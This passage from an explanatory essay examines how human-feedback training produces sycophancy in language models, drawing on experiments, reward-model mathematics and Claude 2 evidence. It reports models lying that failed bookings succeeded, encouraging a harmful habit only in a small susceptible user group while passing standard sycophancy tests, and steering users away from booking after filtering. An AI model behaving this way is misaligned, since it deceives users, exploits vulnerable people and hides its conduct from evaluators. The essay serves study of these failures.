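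Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, when the booking tool failed, the model told users that it had made the booking, because they couldn't see the error and rewarded good news. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that these users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage the habit in those users and behaved properly with the other 98%.

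Average ratings would hardly reveal this. If 2% of users were susceptible and their thumbs-up rate rose from 30% to 90% while nobody else's changed, the overall rate would rise by only 1.2 percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal it either. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse on them than it had before training.

Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, although they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

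The study involved no real users, and the researchers wrote cues into the users' descriptions to mark who was susceptible. They report that the exact cue did not matter. The experiment shows that a model trained this way can learn to identify and exploit a small group of users if their ratings reward it, but it doesn't measure how many real users give such ratings.

### What sycophantic answers do to users

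Evidence about how sycophancy affects people is more recent. Cheng and colleagues give their conclusion in the title of a 2026 paper in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite this paper, along with OpenAI's account, to support the claim that sycophancy can erode trust and reinforce false or harmful beliefs.

If a chatbot's agreement strengthens a user's false beliefs, it also changes the feedback she gives later. Suppose the chatbot confirms her false belief that a colleague is working against her. She may then give the next answer that agrees with her a higher rating because she has become surer of that belief. A developer who assumes that her standards and beliefs are fixed would read the higher rating as evidence that the answers had improved. This is the café newcomer's problem again, except that here the developer's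 own system is reinforcing the false belief.

### Rewards that come from tests and AI judges

Developers combine human preferences with other training signals. Claude 2's reward model combined human judgements of helpfulness with AI judgements of harmlessness. In a 2025 account, OpenAI listed user approval as one signal among several and said that the signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but it didn't give the weights. Someone has to decide how much a user's approval counts relative to the correctness of an answer, and that decision is a normative assumption.

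Tests can replace a human rater where a computer can check the result, for instance by running a program, but they work only as well as they cover what people want. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the programming reward was an automatic check designed to imitate hurried human evaluators. It accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests, and training produced programs that passed both but were still wrong. Using the full set of tests gave better results, but no comparable set exists for tasks such as giving advice about a quarrel with a friend.

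An AI judge can assess that kind of advice, but someone has to specify the criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring guidelines for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The guidelines for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with a judge that followed guidelines either for or against each of 20 values.

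| Judge's guidelines | Inappropriate agreement after training |
|---|---|
| Favour the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Favour its opposite | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the model was more likely to agree inappropriately when the guidelines favoured the value. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. Still, an AI judge keeps the assumption about the rater and moves it into the guidelines, where developers can at least read and change it.

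### Which explanation fits

In the 2023 experiment, paid workers who chose the agreeing answer seem to have missed the error rather than simply preferred agreement, since they did worse on harder misconceptions and had nothing to gain from flattery. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to interpret, because a voter who picks the answer that supports her side in a quarrel may want support, or may believe that she is right and the answer is accurate.

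A reward model can also favour agreement with invalid claims when raters judge well. Suppose 80% of users' claims are valid, and raters choose the more agreeable answer 60% of the time for valid claims and 45% of the time for invalid ones, or 57% of the time overall. A reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones will then score the more agreeable answer higher by ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28, for every claim, including the invalid ones, for which raters preferred the correction 55% of the time.

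Training can create the problem even if the reward model is right on average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this case mathematically. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with a false claim, and let τ again be the strength of the penalty for drift. By their result, the share after ideal training is

pA / (pA + (1 − p)C),

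where A and C are the averages of exp(reward / τ) over the agreeing and the correcting answers. The exponential gives rare high scores a great deal of weight.

Suppose half the original answers agree with the user and half correct the user. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0 and 1% are charming enough to score 3, so corrections score much higher on average. With τ at 1, training reduces the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 30%. With τ at one third, training gives high scores more weight, and the share rises from 50% to 80%.

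This explanation predicts that sycophancy should fall under light training and rise under heavy training. The evidence from Claude 2 is mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used its reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two forms of sycophancy declined. During Claude 2's full training, some forms increased. But sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training, which don't use the reward model, probably contributed too. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this gap predicted whether training increased sycophancy.

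Developers can test some of these explanations by comparing average rewards for agreement and correction, varying the strength of training, and checking whether the reward model treats valid and invalid claims differently. These tests don't show why a rater chose the agreeable answer. A researcher could investigate that by telling the rater the facts and asking her to choose again. If she switched to the correction, she had probably missed the error, and if she still chose the agreeable answer, she probably wanted the support.

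That experiment doesn't settle which of a user's answers a chatbot should follow. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This assumes that a person's later judgement is a better guide to her values than her first reaction. That assumption is often sensible, but a user who has spent months with an agreeable chatbot may be very satisfied with it, partly because she has learned from it to expect agreement.
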